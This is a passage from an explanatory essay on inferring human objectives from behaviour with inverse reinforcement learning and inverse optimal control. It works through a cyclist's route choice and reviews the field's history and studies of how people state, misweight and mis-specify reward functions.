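# Inferring human objectives from behaviour with inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning

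## What it means to infer an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control are methods for working out what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Both look for a reward function or a cost function under which the recorded behaviour would be a good choice. Engineers use the result to build machines that pursue the same goals, and economists use it to predict how people would react to a tax that no government has tried.

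People often infer objectives from behaviour. Someone who regularly walks past a nearby café to reach one further away probably prefers the second by enough to make up for the extra walk. Formal methods are meant to estimate the strength of that preference and specify the assumptions about the walker on which the estimate depends.

### A cyclist on the way to work

In a simple example, a cyclist chooses between two routes to work each morning. Route A takes 20 minutes and crosses 3 busy junctions, while route B takes 26 minutes and crosses 1. She dislikes both riding time and busy junctions. Each minute counts −0.5 and each junction counts −2, so avoiding one junction is worth 4 extra minutes of riding to her.

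| Route | Minutes | Busy junctions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | −10 − 6 = −16 |
| B | 26 | 1 | −13 − 2 = −15 |

Route B takes her 6 minutes longer but has 2 fewer junctions. Avoiding those junctions is worth 8 minutes to her, so she takes B, for a net gain equivalent to 2 minutes. An observer, such as a programmer who wants to build her a route planner, can see the map, the riding times, the junction counts and the route she takes, but not her weights of −0.5 per minute and −2 per junction.

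The standard vocabulary for such problems comes from the *Markov decision process*, a model of decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as the common framework for the work in economics and machine learning. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the cyclist being at the fork by the station on a dry road. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left or riding straight on. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state after she acts. If a swing bridge on route B opens one morning in ten, riding towards it has a 90% chance of leading to the far bank and a 10% chance of leading to a queue. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how she got there. If yesterday's long ride slows her down today,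 the state must include her tiredness.

The *reward function* gives each state and action a number, and the agent tries to make the sum of those numbers over time large. A *cost function* is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to keep the sum small. The cyclist's cost, for example, is 0.5 per minute plus 2 per junction. Control engineers mostly write costs and machine-learning researchers mostly write rewards, but the two forms are equivalent.

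Minutes and junctions are *features*, measurable properties of a situation that the reward function weights. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum of features in the chapter on learning from demonstrations in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. The value of a course of action is then the sum of each feature's expected total multiplied by the same weight. For the cyclist, all that matters is that route A has 20 minutes and 3 junctions, and route B has 26 minutes and 1 junction. If she also cared about hills, a model with only these two features could not represent that preference.

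A *discount factor*, usually written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99 per minute, a busy junction 20 minutes ahead counts at about 82% of its full weight, or −1.64 instead of −2. Discounting keeps the total finite when a process has no end. The example uses γ = 1, which means no discounting, because a ride to work ends.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "At the fork by the station, turn towards route B" is part of a policy. A full policy also covers states the cyclist never reaches, which are missing from her recorded rides. Economists usually call this a decision rule and use "policy" for what governments do. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as the GPS trace of one morning's ride.

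*Regret* is the true value that someone loses by following a given policy instead of the best one. If the planner sends the cyclist down route A every morning, her regret is −15 − (−16) = 1 per ride, equivalent to 2 minutes. Regret is calculated from her true reward, regardless of the reward stored in the planner. A planner that wrongly equates each junction with 10 minutes of travel for her would still recommend B, so her regret would be zero.

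### The forward problem and the inverse problem

In the forward problem the objective goes in and behaviour comes out. The usual method works with a value function V(s), the largest expected sum of rewards that the agent can still collect from state s. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state to the agent is the best available combination of the immediate reward, r(s, a), and the average value of the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities p. On a short trip, one can calculate this value backwards from the office door, where the remaining value is zero, to the fork. Suppose the swing bridge opens one morning in ten and delays the agent by 10 minutes when it does. This lowers the expected value of route B by 0.5, to −15.5, which is still better than route A. Rawat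 and Rust note that, ties aside, each state has a single best action, so the forward problem normally has one answer.

The inverse problem runs the other way. The observer knows the transition probabilities and the behaviour, and wants the reward. Write m for the cyclist's cost per minute and j for her cost per junction. Choosing route B makes sense only if

26m + j ≤ 20m + 3j

which simplifies to j ≥ 3m. So a junction is worth at least 3 minutes to her. That is real information, and it came from a single turn at a fork. The true figure of 4 minutes satisfies the inequality, but so does 5, and so does 50. Doubling both costs changes nothing either. Even m = j = 0 passes, because a cyclist who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer A; Gammelli and colleagues give this all-zero reward as the trivial solution that any method has to rule out.

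The inequality assumes that she chose the route that was better by her own standards. If she was half asleep and followed another cyclist, it is very weak evidence of what she prefers. It also does not show how she made the choice. For example, she may never have counted junctions. The inferred reward is a compact description under which her choices are best, but matching her choices does not by itself show that she uses anything like it.

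### Inferring a reward and copying behaviour

If the aim is a machine that rides as the cyclist does, copying her may seem simpler than inferring her reward. In *behaviour cloning*, one collects demonstrations and adjusts a model, such as a neural network, until its actions match the recorded ones. Rawat and Rust point out that, with enough pairs of states and actions, one can learn a person's decision rule without assuming that the actions were optimal. This is an advantage over inferring the reward, which requires some such assumption from the start.

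Copying an expert's actions can fail when the situation changes. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that has to drive across a city quickly and learns from an expert's routes. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. Small errors can compound, because each one can take the robot further from the roads in its recordings, where its next action is likely to be worse. A robot that has learned a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can rank roads it has never been shown.

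The same thing happens to the cyclist's planner when roadworks add 5 minutes to route B. The route now totals −15.5 − 2 = −17.5, against −16 for A, so she would switch to A. A planner that copied her old rides still sends her down B, with a regret of 1.5 each morning, while a planner that has the weights −0.5 and −2 recalculates the totals and switches to A.

Gammelli and colleagues add that a policy that is best for the expert may not be best for a learner with a different body or different capabilities. For example, a friend might have exactly the cyclist's preferences but ride at two-thirds of her speed. Route A takes him 30 minutes and route B takes him 39, which gives scores of −21 and −21.5. He should take A rather than copy her choice of B.

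A policy depends on both what a person wants and what their environment allows, while a reward function describes only what they want. If the environment changes, one can therefore keep the reward function and compute a new policy from it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early and much-cited paper, built on this idea. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes its description of the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

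Economists make a similar argument about taxes. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust recount how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed the market under other rates. In those calculations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The forecast is only as good as the estimated preferences, but it would hardly have been possible without them.

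Still, an inferred reward can predict behaviour in new conditions only as far as the evidence has determined it. After the roadworks, the cyclist's choice depends on whether 2 junctions are worth 11 minutes to her, or 5.5 minutes each. An observer who has only seen her prefer B in the old conditions knows that a junction is worth at least 3 minutes, which is not enough to predict her choice. An observer who had guessed 10 minutes would have predicted every earlier ride correctly but would be wrong on the first morning of the roadworks.

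Theorists have found the same limit in general form. Many rewards can make the same policy optimal, so a learned reward may not produce the right behaviour under new transition probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it will, under any transition probabilities, if the demonstrations come from at least two experts whose environments differ enough. For a single expert, they give a condition under which the reward transfers to small changes. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that some changes to the reward do not affect the best behaviour in a given environment, so no number of demonstrations recorded there can reveal them, though they may matter a good deal elsewhere. They therefore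 measure success by the regret in the worst of a set of environments, with a term added to the value for randomness in the policy.

Inferring the objective is not always better than copying the behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa et al., 2018) suggests asking whether the reward or the policy describes the desired behaviour more economically. For a four-legged robot that has to place its feet on rough ground, the reward does, because a learned preference among footholds carries over to new terrain. For other tasks, the demonstrated movements are already the shortest description. The cyclist's planner, for example, would need only "turn towards B" if her two routes never changed. In some cases copying is hard even to set up, such as when learning from images that contain no measurements of how the expert's body moved, and the learner then has to infer what the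 expert wanted.

### Where the question came from

Control engineers posed the inverse problem decades before machine-learning researchers did. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the problem's constraints and worked back to the criterion function, or functions, that lead to that policy. They solved some simple cases.

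Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, put the question in the form that has lasted: given a control law (the engineer's term for a policy), find *all* the performance indices, of which there may be many, for which it is optimal. Kalman gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs, where a stable control law is optimal exactly when it meets a certain condition at every frequency. He was interested in control laws themselves, writing, "We might thereby discover general properties shared by all optimal control laws".

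A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, applied Kalman's inverse problem to a human operator instead of a control law. They worked at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation under a NASA contract, and they were unhappy with how engineers used optimal control. The theory required a performance index, but designers often tried one index after another until the resulting controller looked good, so the real standard was the designer's judgement. People in the field also kept remarking that human operators seemed to perform optimally, but they could not say what the operators optimised, so Obermayer and Muckler proposed to calculate it.

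One study took published mathematical models of people doing tracking tasks, in which a person watches an error on a display and moves a control to cancel it. It then applied Kalman's solution for the best control law in reverse, inferring the costs from the control law. The resulting weights showed how much the operator seemed to mind each kind of error compared with using the control. The study had to assume quadratic costs, ignore the operator's reaction delay, and leave out any cost that depended on two variables jointly.

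In the simplest case, an operator with a constant objective should show a roughly constant product of gain and bandwidth (how strongly and how fast the person responds), and earlier experimenters had measured about that. In the more complicated cases, some weights came out negative, which taken literally would mean that those operators welcomed larger errors. Obermayer and Muckler did not read the weights that way. They had few subjects, generally one for each condition, and the models they had borrowed might have left out quantities to which the operators responded. When they added one such quantity to one of the models, they could get a set of positive weights. The instructions to the subjects had also been vague, so different people may have been pursuing different aims. Obermayer and Muckler called the data inconclusive, which seems right, because a strange-looking objective can come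 from a strange operator or from a wrong model of an ordinary one, and the weights alone are not enough to tell which.

They also saw that inferring an objective is uninformative if the analyst may choose any loss function, because every control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function. Like Kalman, they avoided this problem by restricting in advance which objectives and systems they would consider.

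Economists came to the problem from the study of choice. In 1973 Daniel McFadden worked out how to estimate preferences from one-off choices among a few options, and in 1987 John Rust extended the approach to choices that unfold over time. The person in Rust's model always takes the best action, but only that person can see some of the factors that make it best, so the choices look partly random to an observer. This work is called structural estimation because it estimates the preferences and beliefs underlying the behaviour instead of just summarising the behaviour.

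In machine learning, the question dates from Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had several reasons for asking it. The reward functions of people and animals cannot be observed directly. A machine that learns a task from a demonstrator might do better if it first learned what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. And an analyst often knows which factors matter to someone but not the rates at which that person trades them off, as with the cyclist's observer.

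Two years later Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms, for Markov decision processes in which the observed behaviour is optimal. They began by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This is Kalman's question in a new setting, and the same difficulty arose because the question has many answers. To choose among them, they preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as much as possible from other policies. One of their three algorithms needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is the kind of evidence a real observer is likely to have.

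Economists and machine-learning researchers developed their methods separately but, as Rawat and Rust show, arrived at much the same mathematics. Economists mostly want to know what people would do, and how well off they would be, if the rules changed, while machine-learning researchers mostly want a reward function they can use to train a machine.

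## Deciding whether people can state the objective themselves

The obvious way to find out what the cyclist wants is to ask her. If she can say that she dislikes travel time and busy junctions, that avoiding one junction is worth 4 extra minutes, and that nothing else matters, a programmer can enter −0.5 per minute and −2 per busy junction into the route planner without recording any rides. Inferring the same numbers takes data and assumptions about how she chooses, so it is only worth doing where asking would go wrong.

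Asking a person to state her objective can go wrong in four ways. She may forget something she cares about. She may remember everything but misjudge how much each thing matters to her. She or the programmer may write a formal reward that doesn't mean what they intended. Or she may have no settled preference to report. It helps to distinguish these problems because they need different remedies. For example, a reminder can fix forgetting but not a badly written reward.

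### Forgetting

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) measured how many of their own objectives people forget, using MBA students who had recently chosen a business school. The students imagined making that choice again and listed every relevant objective they could think of. They then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of those matched an objective they had already listed.

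The 62 students who completed the task correctly came up with an average of 6.0 relevant objectives by themselves and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw them. Many of the objectives they missed were important. 71% of the students had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

Lack of effort does not seem to explain the students' omissions. If it did, those who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most items afterwards, but the correlation was slightly positive and not significant. In a second study, executive MBA students ranked their objectives a week after listing them, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of unaided. This time 35% had missed their most important objective. In a third study, students choosing a summer internship had a week to think and could consult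 other people, but on average they still listed only 6.8 relevant objectives and missed 7.9.

A list of thirty attractive phrases encourages people to tick items, and it may have suggested some objectives that the students had never held. To check for this, the third study added a decoy to the final ratings, "allows me to mentor other employees", which no student had mentioned. Its average importance was 2.9 out of 9, compared with 6.8 for the objectives students had missed and 7.4 for those they had listed, so the students were not endorsing everything they were shown. I wouldn't rely on the exact proportion of one half, but people clearly leave out objectives they care about.

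A reward function gives zero weight to anything it leaves out. Suppose the cyclist forgets to mention that she hates unlit paths. A third route, along a canal, takes 22 minutes and crosses 1 busy junction, so it scores −13 on the weights she stated, better than −15 for route B. If avoiding the dark is worth another 5 to her, the canal route's true total is −18 and the planner has chosen the worst of the three routes. Her recorded rides might reveal the mistake, since she never takes the canal in December, but only if the observer also recorded the lighting.

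Better prompts help people list more of their objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, gave 295 MBA students a second chance to extend their lists, which had 6.4 objectives on average. Simply asking students to review their lists added only 0.55 objectives. Telling them that most people miss half of their objectives, and that more thought usually helps, added 2.77. Including a challenge to find at least nine more raised this to 4.87, and students rated the additions about as important as their original entries.

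In another experiment, students who saw four sample objectives missed more of the relevant objectives than students who saw none, possibly because the samples fixed their attention on one kind of objective. Even after the successful prompts, a master list of about 30 items brought out many more objectives. Bond and colleagues therefore recommend that people write a list alone, then try to double it, and only then look at a template.

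### Misjudging the weights

A reward function needs a weight for each feature, so even a complete list of features is not enough. An old argument holds that people can't supply the weights because they don't know what influences their behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which something had changed people's behaviour and compared the change with what those people said about it.

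In one of the experiments, people wrote essays against their own opinions, apparently by free choice, and their opinions shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions as their old ones. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their behaviour, they mostly apply general theories about what would plausibly cause it, and are right when the theory happens to fit. On this account, reports are accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. The cyclist is therefore fairly likely to report correctly how travel time and busy junctions affect her choice, but less likely to recognise that the smell of a bakery draws her to route B, if it does.

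More recent studies put numbers on the gap. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked people to choose between hypothetical high schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. After 14 choices, participants said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The researchers estimated the value U that each participant put on each level of an attribute, and calculated the weight revealed by the choices as

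weight of attribute j = 100 × (max Uⱼ − min Uⱼ) / Σᵢ (max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ)

An attribute's weight is the difference in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these differences across all attributes. Across four studies, the average correlation between stated and revealed weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly by their stated weights, the correlation was still only 0.79, because 14 choices give a noisy estimate of the revealed weights. The stated and revealed weights predicted different schools in 16 to 21% of decisions, which is probably the more useful figure for someone building a machine to choose on a person's behalf.

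Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found a much more favourable result in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films with nine attributes each, then reported the weights they had used. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the person did, which suggests that people were doing more than guessing from their own behaviour.

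Morris and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underestimated how well people can describe their own choices by assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Only 40% of their participants did. The rest used shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. A model that ignores the shortcut fits the wrong weights, and when the person's own account differs from those weights, researchers wrongly conclude that the person is mistaken.

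The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights within each person, so knowing which attributes they ignored is enough to give someone much of the correlation. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated each attribute's weights across people, which tests whether those who claimed to care most about graduation rates did care more than others. When Morris and colleagues kept only each person's three heaviest attributes, the correlation for films fell to 0.42, though it stayed at 0.71 and 0.80 for homes. People seem to know roughly what matters to them but to be less sure how much of one attribute they would trade for another. Both studies also made the task easier than it usually is, by supplying the list of attributes and asking straight after the choices.

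The form of the question also matters. Routes A and B differ by 6 minutes, worth 3 units of reward to the cyclist, and by 2 busy junctions, worth 4 units, so by the formula above junctions carry 4/7, or 57%, of the weight. Adding a 23-minute route with 9 busy junctions raises their share to 84%, although her reward function hasn't changed. The answer to "How important are junctions to you?" therefore depends on which routes are being compared. "How many extra minutes would you ride to avoid one junction?" is a better question because its answer stays the same whatever the routes, and a programmer can use it directly.

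### Writing the wrong reward

Even someone who knows exactly what they want can fail to express it as a reward function. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) isolated this problem in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by giving people a task whose goal was already precise. The 30 participants, most of them graduate students, all had experience of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

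The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent could move, eat or drink. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal was to be fed for as many steps as possible. Participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

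Participants could have written a correct reward function by copying the goal, with a reward of 1 for every step when the agent was fed and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from that. Yet 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Most of these faulty functions worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners.

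The main cause was that participants misunderstood how the reward values work. 83% described ranking the four conditions by how good each one was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best (1.0), being hungry and thirsty was worst (−1.0), and being hungry but not thirsty (0.3) was better than being thirsty but not hungry (−0.35).

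This ranking is reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. It can collect 0.3 at almost every step by standing at the water and drinking. The longest walk to the food takes 9 steps, and the chance of completing it without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If the agent becomes thirsty on the way, it loses 1.0 per step until it gets back to the water. With these numbers, the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

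This was one toy problem. Participants had an hour and a small cash incentive to submit an agent that performed well, which may have encouraged them to add hints. But practitioners usually work under similar pressure. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, adjusting it until the agent's behaviour looked right.

Published reward functions have the same problem. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined reward functions from research on self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both totals, seven gave the higher total to the car that crashed, because the reward for driving halfway outweighed the penalty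 for crashing.

The two remaining reward functions put the outcomes in the right order, but that doesn't show that they penalise a crash by enough. To find out, Knox and colleagues used an *indifference point*. Write G for the total reward of a trip and p for the chance that the trip succeeds. The reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

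An invented reward function gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 60 for a crash. On a 10 km trip, success scores 100, a crash halfway scores 50 − 60 = −10, and staying parked scores 0. This ranks the three outcomes correctly. But driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of success, p, is 1/11. The reward function therefore favours driving unless at least ten trips in eleven end in a crash, which is one crash every 6 km. A designer who wanted the car to stay parked unless it averaged 500,000 km between crashes would have to raise the penalty from 60 to 5 million.

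Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would permit a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States, by Knox and colleagues' estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small, since a learner penalised heavily for every early crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, which keeps the training aid separate from the statement of what people want.

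The comparison of outcomes and the indifference point are two of the article's eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four in this table indicates a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning. The questions apply each check to the cyclist's planner.

| Check | Question for the route planner |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does it reward habits, such as keeping to cycle lanes, instead of results? |
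| Order of preference | Does it ever score a ride that everyone would call worse above a better one? |
| Indifference point | How much risk of a crash would it accept to save a minute? |
| Learnable loophole | Could it collect reward by circling and never arriving? |
| Missing attribute | Does it leave out something she cares about, such as lighting? |
| Redundant attribute | Does it charge for waiting at red lights and again for the same minutes? |
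| Trial-and-error design | Did the programmer adjust the weights until one algorithm did well? |
| Incomplete description | Did the programmer leave the discount factor or the end of the ride unstated? |

Several of these checks use comparisons because people often find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to score either one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 people tuned reward weights by hand for a simulated lunar lander, and their weights varied widely, especially those for crashing and for landing safely. Their actual views on crashing presumably varied less. Comparisons give people a way to check such weights. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a score for how well a reward function's ranking of recorded attempts agrees with a person's. When practitioners had to choose between reward functions, 64% liked it least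 when they had only the reward functions to look at.

One can also choose comparisons to fill known gaps in the objective. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a coffee-carrying robot starts with one feature underspecified, such as how far to stay from a laptop, and asks people to compare movements chosen to settle that feature. But the participants knew all the relevant features from the start, and a comparison can't reveal a forgotten feature unless the options happen to differ in it.

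People can also describe the goal in ordinary language and have a language model write the reward function, but the model may translate the goal incorrectly. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) reports that, in some cases on a simulated kitchen task, only 2 of 8 single-level reward functions written by a model produced an agent that could finish the task.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

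The studies so far show that people state objectives imperfectly, but they don't show that behaviour is a better source. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, compared the two directly. They showed 35 people eight pictures of boxes packed with red, green and blue objects. All the pictures followed the same 12 rules about which colours should touch and which should lie on a particular side of another, but the researchers didn't state the rules.

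Each participant packed eight boxes to follow whatever patterns they had noticed, described the patterns in ordinary language, and then wrote them in a formal language that the researchers had just taught them. An algorithm looked for rules that all eight of the participant's boxes obeyed, and discarded those that randomly packed boxes were also reasonably likely to obey. The table gives the share of participants for whom each method recovered a rule, averaged over groups of three rules.

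| Rules | Inferred from packed boxes | Ordinary language | Formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 100% | 94% | 83% |
| 4–6 | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| 7–9 | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| 10–12 | 80% | 3% | 2% |

Most participants could describe rules 4 to 6 in words, but few could translate them into formal rules. Hardly any described rules 10 to 12 even in words, although most participants' boxes obeyed them. Participants also judged that a new box packed using the inferred rules matched their own boxes, but that one packed using the formal rules they had written did not.

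The comparison favours demonstration in some ways, though. Participants first practised packing boxes however they liked, then saw the rules in action before they packed their eight boxes or described any patterns. The study therefore measured how well they passed on a pattern they had just seen, not how well they expressed a goal of their own. Someone could obey a rule without noticing it, just by copying the look of a picture. The algorithm also searched for rules in the same formal language that the researchers had used to construct them, an advantage that an observer of the cyclist would not have. Deciding whether an ordinary English sentence expresses a formal rule is partly subjective, as Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge. The study does show that people can reliably act on regularities they don't put into words, but an observer can detect these regularities only if it is looking for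 the right kind.

### Letting a language model fill the gaps

A person who asks for a quick and safe route to work doesn't add that it shouldn't cross a motorway, but a competent assistant would know that. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) distinguishes what the user said from unstated assumptions and requirements. A good answer depends on both, so the model has to estimate the unstated part or ask about it. Language models are good candidates for supplying common wishes that nobody would bother to list, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people usually want.

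Models have had more difficulty with wishes that are particular to one person. In *CUPID* (2025), models were given a user's earlier conversations and had to work out which preference applied to a new request. None scored above 60% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed preferences and invented ones, and they tended to rely more on the most recent conversations than on the relevant ones. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so the 60% figure is out of date.

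A harder problem arises when the user couldn't have answered either. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. For each feature, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or a technical explanation. Nobody stated a preference for all ten without help. After seeing the examples they had requested, participants stated a preference 85% of the time, and after an explanation, 75%. These rates are encouraging, but the study counted any written answer, including one the person might have abandoned a day later.

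Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers who form preferences only when an assistant shows or explains the right thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of five models they tested, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given the full preferences. When it had to talk to a shopper for five turns first, the pair ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models passed 56% in any product category. Most of the loss came from weak reports and shoppers who still didn't know enough to recognise the right item.

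However, each simulated shopper had a fixed target item from the beginning. A patient assistant can help people discover some preferences, such as wanting deep lugs on their hiking boots once they learn about lug depth. But some psychologists think that for many choices, people have no existing preference to discover.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described *preference reversals* in 1971, in which people choose option A over option B when comparing them directly but give B the higher number when rating the two on a scale. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete ranking and construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. The wording of the question can change the answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this work to training language models on human judgements, and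 cites the finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

If this is right, the problem goes beyond poor reporting. Suppose the cyclist chooses route B at the fork but rates route A higher out of ten. Let m be her cost per minute and j her cost per junction. Her choice implies j ≥ 3m and her ratings imply j ≤ 3m. Both hold only if j = 3m, which would make her indifferent between the routes, although she gave a definite answer each time. More data of the same two kinds would not resolve the conflict.

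The objection applies to inferring objectives from behaviour as well as to asking, since the rider's choice at a fork also depends on what she happens to notice there. Behaviour does have one advantage if the planner's job is to choose routes. Unlike her marks out of ten, the rider's route choices come from the kind of situation in which the planner will act.

There are two common replies. One is to treat variation as information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, one may reasonably record a weak preference for A, at least when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently in different contexts. The other, from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), is that some preferences are more stable than others. A liking for a certain style of communication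 tends to last, while tolerance for risk should depend on the circumstances.

In a Markov decision process, the second reply amounts to putting the context into the state. The cyclist may mind junctions more in the rain and minutes more when she is late, and a reward function can include rain and lateness. This works as long as she would stand by the difference on reflection, so it doesn't work for survival and mortality rates. A programmer could add the wording of the question to the state and fit the data very well, but the resulting machine would assign a different value to a patient's life depending on how someone phrased the statistics. In such cases somebody has to decide which answers to count, and the data can't be used to make that decision.

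Researchers can also use the effect of wording deliberately. Methods that learn a reward from comparisons assume some rule by which people compare, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether rephrasing the question brings people closer to the assumed rule. Wording that directed people to the change in expected total reward improved the learned reward function, but wording that directed them to regret did not do so consistently. The technique is useful, but it makes the learned reward partly a product of the question, as one would expect from Slovic's argument.

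### When a stated objective is enough

People never state an objective perfectly, but a stated objective is good enough if their likely mistakes would not change what the machine does, or would change it only in ways they can accept. A programmer can test for this before collecting any demonstrations.

The programmer first asks the cyclist to list everything that matters to her, then challenges her to double the list, and only then shows her a template. Next, the programmer asks her for the weights, expressed as exchange rates between concrete amounts and given as ranges instead of single numbers. The programmer then computes the best routes under the resulting reward function and shows them to her, because people are better at judging outcomes than formulas. The routes should include some odd ones, such as a very short ride with a high risk of a crash. A few days later, the programmer asks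 her about some of the same trade-offs in a different form. If her answers reverse, she may have no settled preference on that point, and the planner should leave the choice to her.

Suppose her answers are consistent and she says that avoiding a junction is worth between 3 and 6 minutes. Route B takes 6 minutes longer than A but has 2 fewer junctions, so it is at least as good as A anywhere in that range. Her statement is enough to make this decision without recording her rides.

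When roadworks add 5 minutes to route B, the two routes are equally good if she counts each junction as 5.5 minutes, which is inside her range. If the planner sends her down A, she loses at most the equivalent of 1 minute, which happens if a junction is worth 6. If it keeps her on B, she can lose up to 5. If she doesn't mind losing a minute, the planner can choose A and her statement is still enough. If she does mind, or if thousands of cyclists will use the same weights, the programmer needs a narrower range than she can give. Her recorded choices between routes with similar totals are a good place to look for one.

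## Setting up the inference: options, features and recorded behaviour

To infer the cyclist's weights from a recorded ride, the observer must first decide which situations to treat as different, which routes the cyclist could have taken, what would have happened on them, how far ahead she was looking, and which properties of a route she might care about. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the classical method as taking the states, actions and transition probabilities as known and returning a reward function. If any of these inputs is wrong, the error ends up in the reward function, because the method can adjust nothing else.

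### States and missing observations

A detailed state description lets the observer learn habits that depend on conditions, such as taking route B in dry weather and route A in the rain. But each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of states. If her town has 50 forks and the observer also records whether it is raining, whether it is dark, whether schools are open and whether she is late, there are 50 × 16 = 800 states. If 200 recorded rides pass 10 forks each, the observer has 2,000 decisions, an average of 2.5 per state, compared with 40 per fork without the extra conditions. For methods that look for every reward function compatible with the behaviour, *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports that the data needed can grow as fast as the square of the number of states. Sixteen times as many states could therefore require 256 times as much data.

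A coarse description of the state needs less data but may leave out something the person saw. When it does, she usually seems to act differently in the same state. If the description omits the weather, for example, the cyclist seems to switch between routes at random.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, the standard method may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, but it is equally possible that every decision was right.

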